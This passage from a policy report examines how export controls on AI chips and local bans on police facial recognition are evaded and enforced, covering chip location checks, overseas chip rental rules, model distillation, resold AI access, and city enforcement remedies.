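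One obvious weakness is that a chip can't reply if it is switched off, offline or still in its box. Smugglers can keep chips offline and say they haven't installed them yet. Given what Huang said about boxes, that excuse would be believable for weeks or months. It would have become less believable for Company-1, though. Non-working dummies can't answer pings, so by the December inspection the Bureau could have had a list of servers that had never replied, some of them more than six months old.

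### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would make some form of location checking compulsory. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported advanced chips. The mechanism must make it possible to reliably verify whether a chip has been illegally diverted.

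This wouldn't necessarily mean pings, because the bill lets Commerce choose among several options, including "periodic on-site audits" (Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that periodic audits don't have to be random, so a buyer could prepare for them. The Super Micro case supports this criticism. The bill also requires verification only "to the maximum extent practicable", which lets companies argue for the easiest option. Shao (2026), in a law journal note, criticises the bill's ambiguous language and lack of enforcement mechanisms, and thinks it could harm American chip companies without improving security.

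In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says that Nvidia's representatives privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment. Foster isn't neutral, but CSET also concluded that location verification was feasible, at a cost.

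Nvidia's main public objection is about security. In August 2025, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that building backdoors or remote off-switches into chips would be a gift to hackers. He compared them to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device with built-in government access. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, replies that the Clipper Chip let the authorities read people's messages, whereas a location check only shows where a chip is. This answers the comparison fairly well, but any new software on a chip can have flaws, and customers abroad may worry that a later law will add an off-switch.

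In response to worries about government surveillance, the group says that companies, not the government, would hold the location data, and would notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. This would protect customers' privacy, but a company could then decide whether to report a buyer it wants to keep. To avoid such conflicts of interest, CSET recommends that an independent organisation certified by the Bureau run the system.

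In early December 2026, Congress was still considering the bill, one of three chip-security bills that might be added to its annual defence bill. On 3 December, the day of Huang's testimony, the Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott, backed adding a package of stricter chip measures to the defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

Even if the bill passes and the pings work, they will show only where a chip is. A chip in a Malaysian data centre would pass every location check even if a company in China were renting it over the internet.

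## Renting chips abroad and copying models' abilities

A company in Beijing can train an AI model on Nvidia chips it doesn't own by renting time on them in a Malaysian data centre, sending its program and training data over the internet, and downloading the finished model. This was legal until November 2026 because American export rules covered where chips went and who received them, and renting changed neither.

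### Why the export rules missed renting

In January 2009, the Bureau of Industry and Security advised that supplying computing power over the internet was not subject to its export regulations. It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a law firm's guide for its clients. The 2022 chip controls did not change this position.

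Since 17 November 2023, the Bureau has required exporters to get a licence before supplying advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even for a subsidiary abroad. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes guidance from May 2026 confirming that the requirement still applied. A Chinese company therefore couldn't buy H100s for its own data centre in Singapore without a licence, but it could rent H100s from a Singaporean company that had bought them.

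The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, pointed out that these rentals were neither secret nor illegal. At least eleven state-linked Chinese entities had sought restricted American technology through cloud services in other countries. Similarly, a Pittsburgh detective may not run a facial recognition search but may accept the result of one run by the state of Pennsylvania.

A Chinese company that rents chips abroad can sign an ordinary contract for the newest hardware, and the data centre maintains the machines, whereas Nvidia won't service smuggled ones. But the data centre's owner can cut off a tenant at any time, and the American government can put pressure on the owner. The government has little power over smuggled chips once they are running in Shenzhen.

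### How much computing power Chinese companies rent

In December 2025, Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips. The Carnegie Endowment also reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centres, and that Chinese customers have reserved much of the new capacity there on five- to seven-year contracts.

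Nobody has counted the total. The most detailed estimate, from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, is about 1,026,000 H100-equivalents, with a range from 600,000 to 1.8 million. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a unit used to add up different chips.) A B200 is worth about 2.5 H100s, so the central figure equals 27 deals the size of Tencent's.

ChinaTalk's Monte Carlo simulation starts from a list of known and suspected sources of rented chips, each with a range of plausible sizes. The range is narrow for a company such as INF Tech, whose chip count reporters have confirmed, and wide for the largest unknown, a cluster that Oracle and ByteDance are building in Johor, Malaysia. The ranges for American, European and other Asian data centres came from tender documents and press reports. The simulation picks a random number from each range, adds the numbers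 up and repeats this many times to produce a spread of possible totals. It also multiplies the result by a largely guessed factor to account for undiscovered deals.

Cassia King's *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies rent between 670,000 and about 9 million H100-equivalents. The lower bound comes from reported deals, and King thinks the true number is close to it if the reports are accurate. For the upper bound, she started with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025. Removing sales to China and to companies that don't rent out chips left 16 million. She then subtracted the roughly 5 million that American AI laboratories use, and a further adjustment brought the total available for rent to about 9 million.

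The lower bound and ChinaTalk's estimate are fairly close, but they aren't independent, since both rely on news reports and public documents. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud providers what share of their computing power served Chinese companies, and none would say. In January 2024, the Biden administration proposed a rule that would have made providers identify their customers, but it never took effect. Despite this uncertainty, renting probably gave Chinese companies more computing power than smuggling did. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through 2025.

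Chinese companies seem able to use the rented chips for large training runs, although ChinaTalk doubts it because of the delay in communicating with the chips from China. During training, the chips exchange results with one another many times a second inside the data centre. An engineer in Beijing only has to start the run and check on it, so an extra tenth of a second makes no difference. Alibaba and ByteDance evidently managed it. A better reason for caution is that the million H100-equivalents are scattered across many sites, so no company could use them all for one model.

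### The rule of November 2026

The American government began looking closely at chip renting in the summer of 2026. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot, had drawn attention to the gap, and that by August an American agency was mapping how Chinese companies legally rented chips overseas. Nvidia acted before the government did. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported on 9 November that the company had set its cloud partners a quota of 51 percent non-Chinese. Three days later, *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (AsiaOne, 2026) reported that Chinese companies were trying to rent what they could before the rules tightened.

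The new rule took effect on 19 November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips when the sender knows they will go into a data centre that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule applies wherever the data centre is and covers indirect access. It doesn't ban renting itself, and the Bureau will judge licence applications case by case, so some rentals may continue.

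"Significant" means more than 12 million in total processing performance, the measure that the chip limits use. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, or about 300 B200s. Tencent's Japanese deal is about fifty times the threshold.

The threshold is low enough to rule out training a leading model at one site. At 40 percent of peak speed, a reasonable rate for a large training run, 760 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the figure in California's vetoed bill. They could still train a small model, or run an already trained model for many users.

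The rule also applies to chips that have been delivered. If a data centre later starts renting to Chinese customers above the threshold, its owner or operator needs a licence for the change of use. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that this holds even if they had no part in the original sale. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

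### Gaps in the rule

A company could try to stay under the threshold by dividing the work among several sites. The Bureau anticipated this and adds together "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A Chinese company could still rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators. This would be of little use for training one large model, since chips at different sites couldn't exchange results quickly, but it would work well for running a model, because separate copies can answer different users without communicating. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up sites to be key issues in the public comments, which are due by 19 January 2027.

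Data centres may also have trouble finding out who their customers are. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor belonging to the Malaysian group YTL. The rule covers this kind of indirect access and instructs data centres and exporters to investigate whether anyone in China owns or controls a customer. But the licence requirement depends on what the sender knows, and a chain of intermediaries makes it easier for the sender to remain ignorant or to claim ignorance later.

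The Bureau exempted "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose videos on a social media app or products in an online shop, reasoning that they don't pose the same threat to national security. But some companies that need huge recommender systems, including ByteDance, also train large language models, and the same chips can do both jobs. A company would need a licence to use the chips for a language model instead, but enforcing this would depend on somebody outside the company noticing the switch.

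The rule does not seem to cover data centres in the United States. It applies when somebody exports chips, re-exports them or transfers them within a foreign country, and a data centre in Virginia that buys its chips at home does none of these. The Bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), also describes the problem as data centres in third countries. ("Super intelligence" is the American government's new official term for AI.) The government can at least inspect an American data centre more easily than one in Johor, and Congress could cover it with a separate law on remote access.

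The penalty for existing rentals is vague as well. A data centre that continues them without a licence after the 90 days will "face future export restrictions", which would hurt a company that plans to buy more chips but might not worry one that already has all it needs. The Bureau also says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or tighter chip licensing.

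Lawyers also disagree with the Bureau about what was legal before the new rule. Morrison Foerster says the rule makes "contestable assertions" about the legal status of data centres that had already been serving Chinese companies. Wiley thinks American export controls did not previously prohibit such services. If that is right, the government would struggle to punish anyone for the rentals that built up these companies' computing power, and data centre owners who had relied on the Bureau's own opinions would have a strong complaint.

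### What Chinese laboratories expect to lose

Moonshot is particularly exposed because it rents the computing power it trains its models on and prefers overseas providers, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models*. The company usually leaves about six months between major releases. People familiar with its plans told Reuters that it expected this gap to grow to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power, The Business Times reported. Its next major model, Kimi K4, might not appear until mid-2027.

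A total loss is the worst case for Moonshot, which might instead get licences or rent below the threshold from several providers. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* says the company was looking mainly for chips to run its models, although it also asked about training clusters. Chips for running models would be easier to split among providers. Moving to Europe wouldn't exempt a large cluster from the rule, because the limit on renting applies worldwide.

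Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, had planned to release its flagship model GLM-5.5 in November 2026 and later hoped to finish it by the end of the year. One person familiar with the matter said the new restrictions could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. In the meantime, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which is based on a model with 750 billion parameters, and said a new design let GLM-5.4 match models three or four times that size. If so, Z.AI can make up for some of the missing chips with better engineering.

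These are forecasts from unnamed people, made within days of the rule taking effect. But data centre owners appear to expect a real loss of Chinese business. The Business Times reports that some owners in Asia have been sounding out American clients to replace it. The price of renting an Nvidia B300 fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 a few weeks later. That would fit a drop in Chinese demand, but there may be other reasons.

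### Distillation

A developer that can't get enough chips can save some of the work of training a model through distillation. It sends a stronger model many questions, stores the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The developer never sees the stronger model's parameters and doesn't need the chips that trained it.

For example, a company that wants its model to get better at mathematics could collect a stronger model's worked solutions to 100,000 problems, throw away those with wrong final answers, and train its model on the rest. The stronger model may have learned this skill through a huge number of attempts, most of which failed. The company's model is trained on the successful solutions, so it needs far less computing power to learn the same methods.

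What a model can learn this way depends on what the answers contain. It should learn methods that written solutions show clearly, such as how to break a problem into steps, but it won't gain knowledge that none of the questions touched on. A much smaller model may also be unable to imitate the stronger one on the hardest problems. The copy can pick up the original's mistakes, especially on subjects where the developer can't easily check the answers. The developer still has to build a competent model of its own before any of this is useful. Distillation therefore reduces the number of chips a laboratory needs but doesn't replace them, so a company such as Moonshot or Z.AI would want both.

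Export controls do little about distillation. As Wiley explains, the Bureau has long held that no export takes place when a foreign user runs software on an American server without downloading it. Asking an AI model a question over the internet works the same way. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have controlled the parameters of some advanced models, but it was aimed at people who obtain the model itself, and distillation requires only the model's answers. The Bureau never enforced the rule, and the November 2026 rule formally repealed most of it.

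So far, AI companies have done most of the work to prevent distillation. The Business Times reports that efforts by OpenAI and Anthropic have slowed Chinese developers. One of its sources said GLM-5.5 was delayed partly because of "increasingly effective safeguards". The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes the American government and AI companies as clamping down at the same time on tactics that Chinese developers had long relied on.

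That is some evidence that distillation mattered, since blocking it would hardly delay a model that didn't depend on it. It doesn't show how much of any Chinese model's ability came from an American one. Z.AI lost access to answers and faced new limits on chips within the same few months, so outsiders can't easily separate the two effects.

AI companies have a better reason to enforce this restriction than chip sellers have to look for smugglers. Nvidia loses a sale when it turns away a suspicious buyer, whereas Anthropic loses some fees but also holds back a competitor when it blocks a customer who is copying its model. Copying is hard to detect because each question may look just like one from a student or a programmer. A company can recognize it only from the volume and pattern of the questions, and will lose honest customers if it blocks too readily.

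### Resold access to AI models

Companies that offer AI models over the internet can refuse customers because of where they are or what they want to do. A reseller can get around this by opening accounts that the provider accepts, passing on other people's questions and charging them for the answers. The provider has a record of every question but knows only the reseller's identity. Clearview had the same problem when Leander's police ran searches for Austin.

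A reseller might sell access to a criminal planning cyberattacks, whom the provider would refuse. If the provider finds and closes the resold account, the criminal can switch to an open model, which anyone can download and run, so stricter customer checks would probably stop only some attacks. The checks matter more when the provider's model can do something that no open model can. A buyer the provider has refused then has no open model to switch to, and will pay a reseller more.

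## Why violations stay hidden and go unpunished

People willing to break a ban weigh how likely they are to get caught and what would happen to them if they were. Police officers who arrange forbidden facial recognition searches have had little reason to fear being caught or punished. Chip smugglers risk prison, but the profits can be large enough to outweigh that risk.

### How searches drop out of the record

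The rule that a facial recognition match is only a lead protects suspects, but it also gives police a respectable reason to leave the search out of their reports. Suppose the software suggests a man's name, a detective puts his photograph in a lineup, and the victim of a robbery picks him out. The detective can then ask for a warrant based on the victim's identification. Everything in the report may be true, but a reader would not learn that the man was in the lineup because of a facial recognition search.

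The omission then carries over into court. Since the Supreme Court's 1963 decision in Brady v. Maryland, American prosecutors have had to give defendants any important evidence that could help them. A facial recognition search can easily produce such evidence, for example by ranking three other men above the defendant. The duty extends to what the police know, but in practice a prosecutor can't hand over something the detective never mentioned. Zuhdi Ahmed's prosecutors learned of the New York fire marshal's search only because his lawyer got them to question the detective, which a lawyer who doesn't suspect a search has no reason to do.

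### Borrowed searches in Milwaukee

Milwaukee shows how hard these searches are to find, even for people who know roughly what to look for. Its police had no facial recognition software, so they asked other agencies to run searches for them. The local branch of the ACLU became curious in 2024, when its advocacy director, Amanda Merkwae, read a state appeals court case that mentioned the technology. The police confirmed the practice in April 2025, when they asked the city's civilian Fire and Police Commission to support a deal for free Biometrica licences. According to Morales and Gutierrez in *How public concern stopped facial recognition technology in Milwaukee*, the police said they had been doing this for two or three years.

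*Public outcry over facial recognition technology leads Milwaukee police to ban it* (Holmes, 2026) reports that the ACLU waited five months and threatened to sue before it got a reply to its request for records on facial recognition. The group was told that the police department did not track requests for facial recognition in individual investigations. The city's IT staff then searched for emails from 2020 to 2025 containing the words "facial recognition" and found 196,688.

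That number is almost no help in estimating how many searches there were. It averages about 90 emails a day, and many were probably newsletters, news alerts or replies in long threads. But without a log, the emails were the closest thing to a record of the requests. At one minute per email, reading them all would take one person more than a year and a half of full-time work.

The ACLU narrowed its request to 16 cases that the police had chosen to present to city commissions as examples of how useful facial recognition was. In a handful of them, the police reports didn't mention the technology. Officers had no obvious reason to hide these searches, and they are unlikely to be more open about searches that led to the wrong person.

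Merkwae also told the commission that, based on what defence lawyers had told her, prosecutors appeared not to have disclosed some of the searches. Lawyers who did know about a search and asked how the software worked "hit a brick wall", because the vendors treat their algorithms as trade secrets. Her account of the disclosures is second-hand and she campaigns against the technology, but it is consistent with what one would expect if police reports did not mention the searches.

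In November 2025, the ACLU learned that Milwaukee's police had used other agencies' facial recognition in 18 investigations. Because the records are poor, 18 is probably a minimum.

At a commission meeting on 5 February 2026, commissioner Krissie Fung asked whether the borrowing was continuing. Paul Lough, a police inspector, replied, "As needed, right now we are using" it. Another commissioner, Bree Spencer, said she hadn't known until then that the searches were still happening. The department still had no internal procedures for these searches, only an unfinished draft policy.

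The police also told the meeting that they had begun to log their use of facial recognition, but the log went back only to 2024. If the borrowing started two or three years before April 2025, the log doesn't cover the beginning. The log also seems to contradict the department's earlier statement that it didn't track requests, unless someone compiled it afterwards.

The next day, the police chief, Jeffrey Norman, banned all members of the department from using facial recognition. The commission could not have ordered this, because a state law had taken away its power over police policy. All of the known borrowing came before the ban, so the officers weren't violating it. The case is evidence that these searches easily go unnoticed, and it suggests that a city with a ban could have just as many without knowing.

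Norman's ban is a department directive due to last until the police have a formal policy, and he could withdraw it sooner. The ACLU of Wisconsin welcomed it but said he had to prove that officers were complying. A log of requests would help with that only if officers who break the ban record their violations. Blake (2026) reports in *Despite police department ban, facial recognition technology lingers in Milwaukee’s criminal justice* that in September 2026 Milwaukee County was still prosecuting people in cases that had involved earlier facial recognition searches, and it remained unclear whether all of the defendants knew about the searches.

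### Audits and annual reports

Misuse is much easier to find when a computer records every search. In May 2026, a routine audit of San Francisco's licence plate readers found nearly 300 "improper inquiries" over the previous year, according to 48 Hills. A similar audit would not have caught the San Francisco officers who emailed photographs to a fusion centre, because the centre, not the police department, would hold any log of those searches.

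San Francisco has relied on its police to report their own violations. The first request they have admitted making was in May 2020, but their letter describing it to the city's supervisors came almost three years later (San Francisco Police Department, 2023). By then Secure Justice already had documents about such requests, which it says it received in 2021. KALW (2024) reports that the group's lawsuit alleges the department's annual reports still leave out some requests.

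A review by the City of San Francisco (2025) found that no entity was responsible for monitoring compliance with the surveillance law. The review attributed late disclosures and conflicts of interest in the handling of complaints to this gap. It also noted that 31 older technologies still had no policy governing their use, and it recommended giving an oversight body the authority and resources to monitor compliance.

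In July 2026, however, the supervisors cut the city's audit of surveillance technology from once a year to once every five years. The change was part of a 362-page ordinance that removed or reduced many reporting requirements. City staff had drafted it after using AI to look for redundancies in the city's code. Mission Local (2026) reports that the ordinance passed 7 to 4, although several supervisors had complained that they couldn't make sense of all the changes. Jackie Fielder, one of the four opponents, called the frequency of the surveillance audit "crucial to honoring civil liberties". With five years between audits, a forbidden search might not be discovered until after the officer who requested it had retired.

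### After San Francisco's police admitted violations

Violations can go unpunished even after they are found. San Francisco's police admitted that their officers' requests had broken the ordinance, but the city took no action against the department. The officers themselves may have been disciplined. The San Francisco Police Department (2024) told the supervisors that its Internal Affairs Division had investigated the request of 20 May 2020, but the result is not publicly known. When the police spokesman admitted the violations in May 2024, he did not say whether the department had disciplined anyone, according to SFist (2024).

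San Francisco's ordinance lets residents sue over violations, but only if they first notify the city and the department doesn't correct the violation within 30 days. 48 Hills' *A move to undermine SF’s law that controls police surveillance* (2025) quotes the clause.

A one-month grace period makes sense for paperwork, since a department that has failed to publish a policy can still publish it. It is less clear how a department could correct a search that has already happened. It could delete the results, but none of the requests that San Francisco's police have admitted making produced any. The city could argue that it corrected those violations by training its officers and telling them not to make such requests again. If a court accepted that argument, a department could break the ban repeatedly without losing a case, provided it took similar steps whenever a violation was noticed.

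Secure Justice sued in July 2024. Its director, Brian Hofer, who helped draft the ordinance, claimed that the city had violated it at least 60 times and that the police had "ignored every single right-to-cure letter" (the notices the clause requires). Biometric Update reports that many of the alleged violations involve documents, including 42 policies that the group says the police refused to submit for four years. The facial recognition requests are only part of the case, which was still unresolved in July 2026.

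An earlier lawsuit under the same ordinance failed. In October 2020, residents who had marched in the George Floyd protests sued because the police had watched demonstrators live through a network of cameras. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Williams v. San Francisco* reports that the residents lost in February 2022 without a trial, and The Voice of San Francisco reports that they lost again on appeal. The cameras belonged to a business district and the case did not involve facial recognition, but it tested the same right to sue.

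These lawsuits are expensive, so the ordinance lets people who win recover their lawyers' fees. In September 2025, Matt Dorsey, a San Francisco supervisor, proposed ending fee recovery. He said it had encouraged "baseless but costly lawsuits" that had wasted hundreds of thousands of dollars, and accused Hofer of writing a law he could then profit from. EFF replied that few residents could sue without a chance of recovering their fees. It pointed to a California law on police purchases of military equipment, which EFF says San Francisco's police knowingly ignored because the law had no enforcement mechanism.

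The fee rule mostly rewards people whose claims turn out to be good, because a plaintiff with a baseless claim gets no fees. The residents who lost the camera case were not entitled to any. Dorsey is right, though, that the city pays to defend itself even when it wins.

### Penalties for exporting chips illegally

On paper, the penalties for breaking export controls are far heavier. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, each wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. The Bureau of Industry and Security can also impose a civil penalty of about $375,000 or twice the transaction's value, whichever is greater, and ban the offender from exporting.

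Sentences tend to be much shorter than the legal maximum. In 2021, a court in Los Angeles sentenced Yi-Chi Shih, an electrical engineer, to five years and three months for a scheme to send chips with military uses to China. The maximum for all counts combined was 219 years. Punishment is also slow. Ting-Wei Sun, who has pleaded guilty in the Super Micro case, is due to be sentenced in September 2027, more than two years after the largest known batch of servers allegedly left for China.

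The Bureau has few people to catch smugglers. In the 2025 fiscal year it had a budget of about $191 million and fewer than 600 employees, who also handled export controls on other goods, from machine tools to aircraft parts. About a dozen officers were posted abroad. In the Super Micro case alone, the defendants allegedly sent servers worth more than twice the Bureau's annual budget to China within a few weeks.

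### When evasion pays

The economist Gary Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated breaking the law as a gamble that people take when it looks better than their alternatives. In the simplest version of his model, the gamble pays when

gain > chance of being caught × penalty

Here the penalty includes everything the offender loses by getting caught, such as the proceeds of the crime. Becker's full model also accounts for attitudes to risk. Someone who hates risk may stay honest even when the expected gain from crime exceeds the expected penalty, while someone who likes risk may not.

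Suppose a smuggler buys 100 servers for $30 million and can sell them in China for $36 million, a $6 million profit. If the authorities catch the smuggler before the servers leave, they seize the servers and impose a $1 million fine and five years in prison. Assume the smuggler considers each year in prison as bad as losing $2 million. Getting caught costs $47 million: the $6 million profit, the $30 million of servers, the $1 million fine, and $10 million for the prison term. The table shows what happens if the assumptions change. The numbers are invented, but the pattern holds for many other values.

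| Chance of being caught | Prison term | Who loses the money if the servers are seized | Penalty | Chance × penalty | Does a $6 million gain pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 years | Smuggler | $47 million | $4.7 million | Yes |
| 10% | 10 years | Smuggler | $57 million | $5.7 million | Yes |
| 20% | 5 years | Smuggler | $47 million | $9.4 million | No |
| 20% | 5 years | Chinese buyer | $17 million | $3.4 million | Yes |

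Doubling the prison term makes less difference than doubling the chance of being caught, because a longer term raises only one part of the penalty. This is a reason to fund inspectors and location checks before raising maximum sentences, which courts rarely approach.

The last row matters because buyers in China seem to pay in advance. Prosecutors traced more than $50 million in wire transfers from China to the Hsu network. If the buyer bears the loss when the authorities seize a shipment, the smuggler in this example could expect to profit until the chance of being caught passed 35 percent. Nobody knows the true chance, because calculating it would require counting the smugglers who weren't caught.

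Becker also showed that a government can save money by catching fewer offenders and punishing each one more severely, since raising a fine costs almost nothing. This works only if offenders can pay the fine. A front company whose only asset is a bank account can close instead of paying when the Bureau fines it twice the value of its sales.

An established company can't disappear so easily, but its fine still has to be large to deter it. In 2023, the hard-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay the Bureau $300 million for selling drives to the Chinese company Huawei without licences. The Bureau estimated this at more than twice Seagate's profit on the sales. By Becker's calculation, a company that expects to pay exactly twice its profit when caught still gains from breaking the rules if the chance of being caught is below 50 percent.

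### Why fines fit a police department badly

Becker's calculation assumes that the person who gains from an offence also bears the penalty. A police officer who gets a forbidden search may solve a case and bring the department an arrest, but if a court later awards damages, the city usually pays. Between 2010 and 2023, San Francisco spent roughly $70 million settling lawsuits over alleged police misconduct, according to EFF. Very few of those claims involved surveillance, but they show who bears the cost. An officer deciding whether to email a photograph to Daly City has little reason to worry about San Francisco's legal bills.

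A larger fine doesn't solve this, because taxpayers pay it, including the people the ban protects. Damages are still useful as compensation for someone the police searched for illegally. They also work better against businesses, since a Portland shop that scans its customers has to pay the $1,000 a day itself.

Police chiefs respond to pressure that isn't financial. Norman faced no legal penalty, yet he stopped Milwaukee's searches less than 24 hours after residents and commissioners criticised him in public. His chief of staff said that public trust was "far more valuable" than the technology. But public criticism also depends on somebody finding out about the searches.

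### Who can enforce a city ban

City ordinances offer several remedies besides fines. These remedies differ mainly in who has to act and what that person has to find out first.

| Remedy | Example | Who has to act | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private lawsuit | Oakland | Any member of the public | That the city broke the ban |
| Exclusion of evidence | Minneapolis | A defendant | That a forbidden search led to the evidence |
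| Whistleblower protection | Berkeley | A city employee | That a colleague broke the ban |
| Log of accidental results | Berkeley | The staff who receive a result | That it came from facial recognition |
| Workplace discipline | Brookline | The employee's superiors | That the employee broke the ban |

Oakland's right to sue is the broadest of these because anyone can use it. EFF notes that a court there can order the city to obey the ordinance and award damages to a person whose face the police searched for. A group such as Secure Justice can sue there with a few emails as evidence, without finding the person whose photograph the police used.

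*Garbage In, Gospel Out*, a report by the American defence lawyers' association NACDL, lists the remedies in local surveillance laws. Provisions that let people sue over violations are fairly common, although those in Seattle and Santa Clara County are limited. The report lists none for Berkeley, which leaves enforcement there largely to people inside the city government. Fewer laws bar the use of evidence obtained through violations. NACDL found such provisions only in New Orleans and in Lawrence and Somerville, Massachusetts, and EFF's comparison adds Minneapolis.

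In theory, excluding evidence deters police better than a fine does, because a detective has less reason to request a facial recognition search that could ruin the case. But the exclusion clause has to cover the lineup and any other evidence that followed from the match, since prosecutors seldom show the match itself to a jury. Exclusion also doesn't help people the police never charge. And defendants have to know about the search to challenge it, often before they decide whether to plead guilty, as most American defendants do. Defendants in New Orleans would have had trouble challenging Project NOLA's matches because police records seldom disclosed them.

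There is little sign that anyone has used these remedies successfully against facial recognition. San Francisco's right to sue has led to two cases. The plaintiffs lost one, which was about cameras, and the other is unfinished. District attorney Chesa Boudin's refusal to use the match in the gun case had the same effect as exclusion, but no judge ordered it. EFF describes the clauses in Minneapolis, Berkeley and Brookline but gives no example of anyone using them. That could mean that police there obey the bans, or that nobody has found a violation.

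Berkeley's protection for whistleblowers is the remedy that depends least on outsiders, because a detective may know about a colleague's search that appears in no report. But EFF itself observes that officials often don't want to blow the whistle on their peers. A law can forbid a department to fire an officer who reports a violation, but it can't make other detectives want to work with that officer.

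## Exceptions, reversals and repeal

A city that catches its police getting round a ban can punish them, tighten the rule, or legalise what they were doing. A legislature can repeal a ban, allow the technology under conditions, or add an exception for certain crimes. A ban with an end date can lapse, as California's three-year ban on facial recognition in police body cameras did at the start of 2023. Export controls can loosen even if the list of restricted goods stays the same, because the agency can start granting licences it used to refuse.

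Opponents of a ban can use evidence of evasion to argue for repeal. Suppose a town bans licence plate readers, and a newspaper reveals that its police have been asking a shopping centre's security guard every week to let them check the centre's log. Opponents can argue that the ban protects nobody, since the searches happen anyway, and that open, supervised use would be safer than favours from a guard. Supporters can reply that nobody tried to enforce the ban, and that police shouldn't get a rule repealed by breaking it. The opponents' argument assumes that the police will stop asking the guard once they have a legal way to search.

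### New Orleans changes its mind

The discovery of secret police searches led New Orleans to ban facial recognition in December 2020. According to The Lens, the police had for years denied using it. On 21 July 2022, the council voted 4 to 2 to let police request searches again. Council member Eugene Green introduced the change, according to Police Magazine's *New Orleans Council Approves Police Use of Facial Recognition* (2022).

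New Orleans reversed its ban mainly because of crime. *New Orleans Approves Facial Recognition After Banning the Software in 2020* (Bosch, 2022) reports that the city was facing a level of violence not seen since Hurricane Katrina in 2005. *Facial recognition ban reversed by New Orleans City Council* (Security Journal Americas) adds that the city led the nation in murders halfway through 2022. Mayor LaToya Cantrell, who had asked for the reversal, called facial recognition a "force multiplying tool" in the city's announcement, *Mayor Cantrell Praises Passage of Facial Recognition Technology Ordinance* (2022). The murder figures explain why the council wanted to act, but they aren't evidence that facial recognition would have solved the murders.

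About two weeks later, the council voted 6 to 0 to add conditions. The original proposal required a judge or magistrate to approve each request, which would have been the only check by someone outside law enforcement before a search. The Lens' *Council passes ‘guardrails’ ordinance on police use of facial recognition* (2022) reports that the council dropped this requirement after the criminal court's judges objected that they didn't understand the technology well enough to approve its use. In the final text, the council only urges the court to "accept a role in receiving information" about individual cases.

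New Orleans is a fairly good test of the prediction that a legal route replaces an illegal one. The police made only 19 lawful requests in 2023, while officers got faster help from live alerts sent by Project NOLA, a private camera network.

### Virginia and Vermont

Virginia's 2021 law barred local police from using facial recognition unless the legislature authorised it. By May 2022, legislators and the governor were working to repeal it. Biometric Update's *Tally of facial recognition bans being overturned keeps growing* reports that the legislators and governor tried to placate the ban's supporters with amendments making the state police a "resource" for local forces, but that the state police would not run the searches or manage how local police used the technology.

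The replacement took effect in July 2022, a year after the ban. It lets local police use facial recognition for listed purposes, requires software that scored at least 98 percent in federal accuracy tests, and forbids police to use a match as probable cause for a warrant. A year was probably too short to learn much about how the ban affected crime, or how often police got around it.

Vermont made a much smaller change to its 2020 ban on police use of facial recognition. In 2021 it added an exception for investigations into the sexual exploitation of children. The police must already have a picture of a suspected victim or an identified suspect, and may look for that person only in material they have lawfully seized for the case. An investigator can therefore search a seized hard drive for more pictures of one child, but can't compare a stranger's face with a database of licence photographs.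 An exception this narrow is difficult to stretch to other crimes, and it doesn't let police search the faces of the general public.

### The attempt to authorise live alerts

In 2025 New Orleans considered legalising the live alerts. Police superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick paused them in April and then asked the council to loosen the rules, Axios reports. Green and another council member, Oliver Thomas, sponsored the ordinance. According to Biometric Update's *New Orleans to vote on nation’s first real-time facial recognition policing program*, a police legal official wrote the detailed version.

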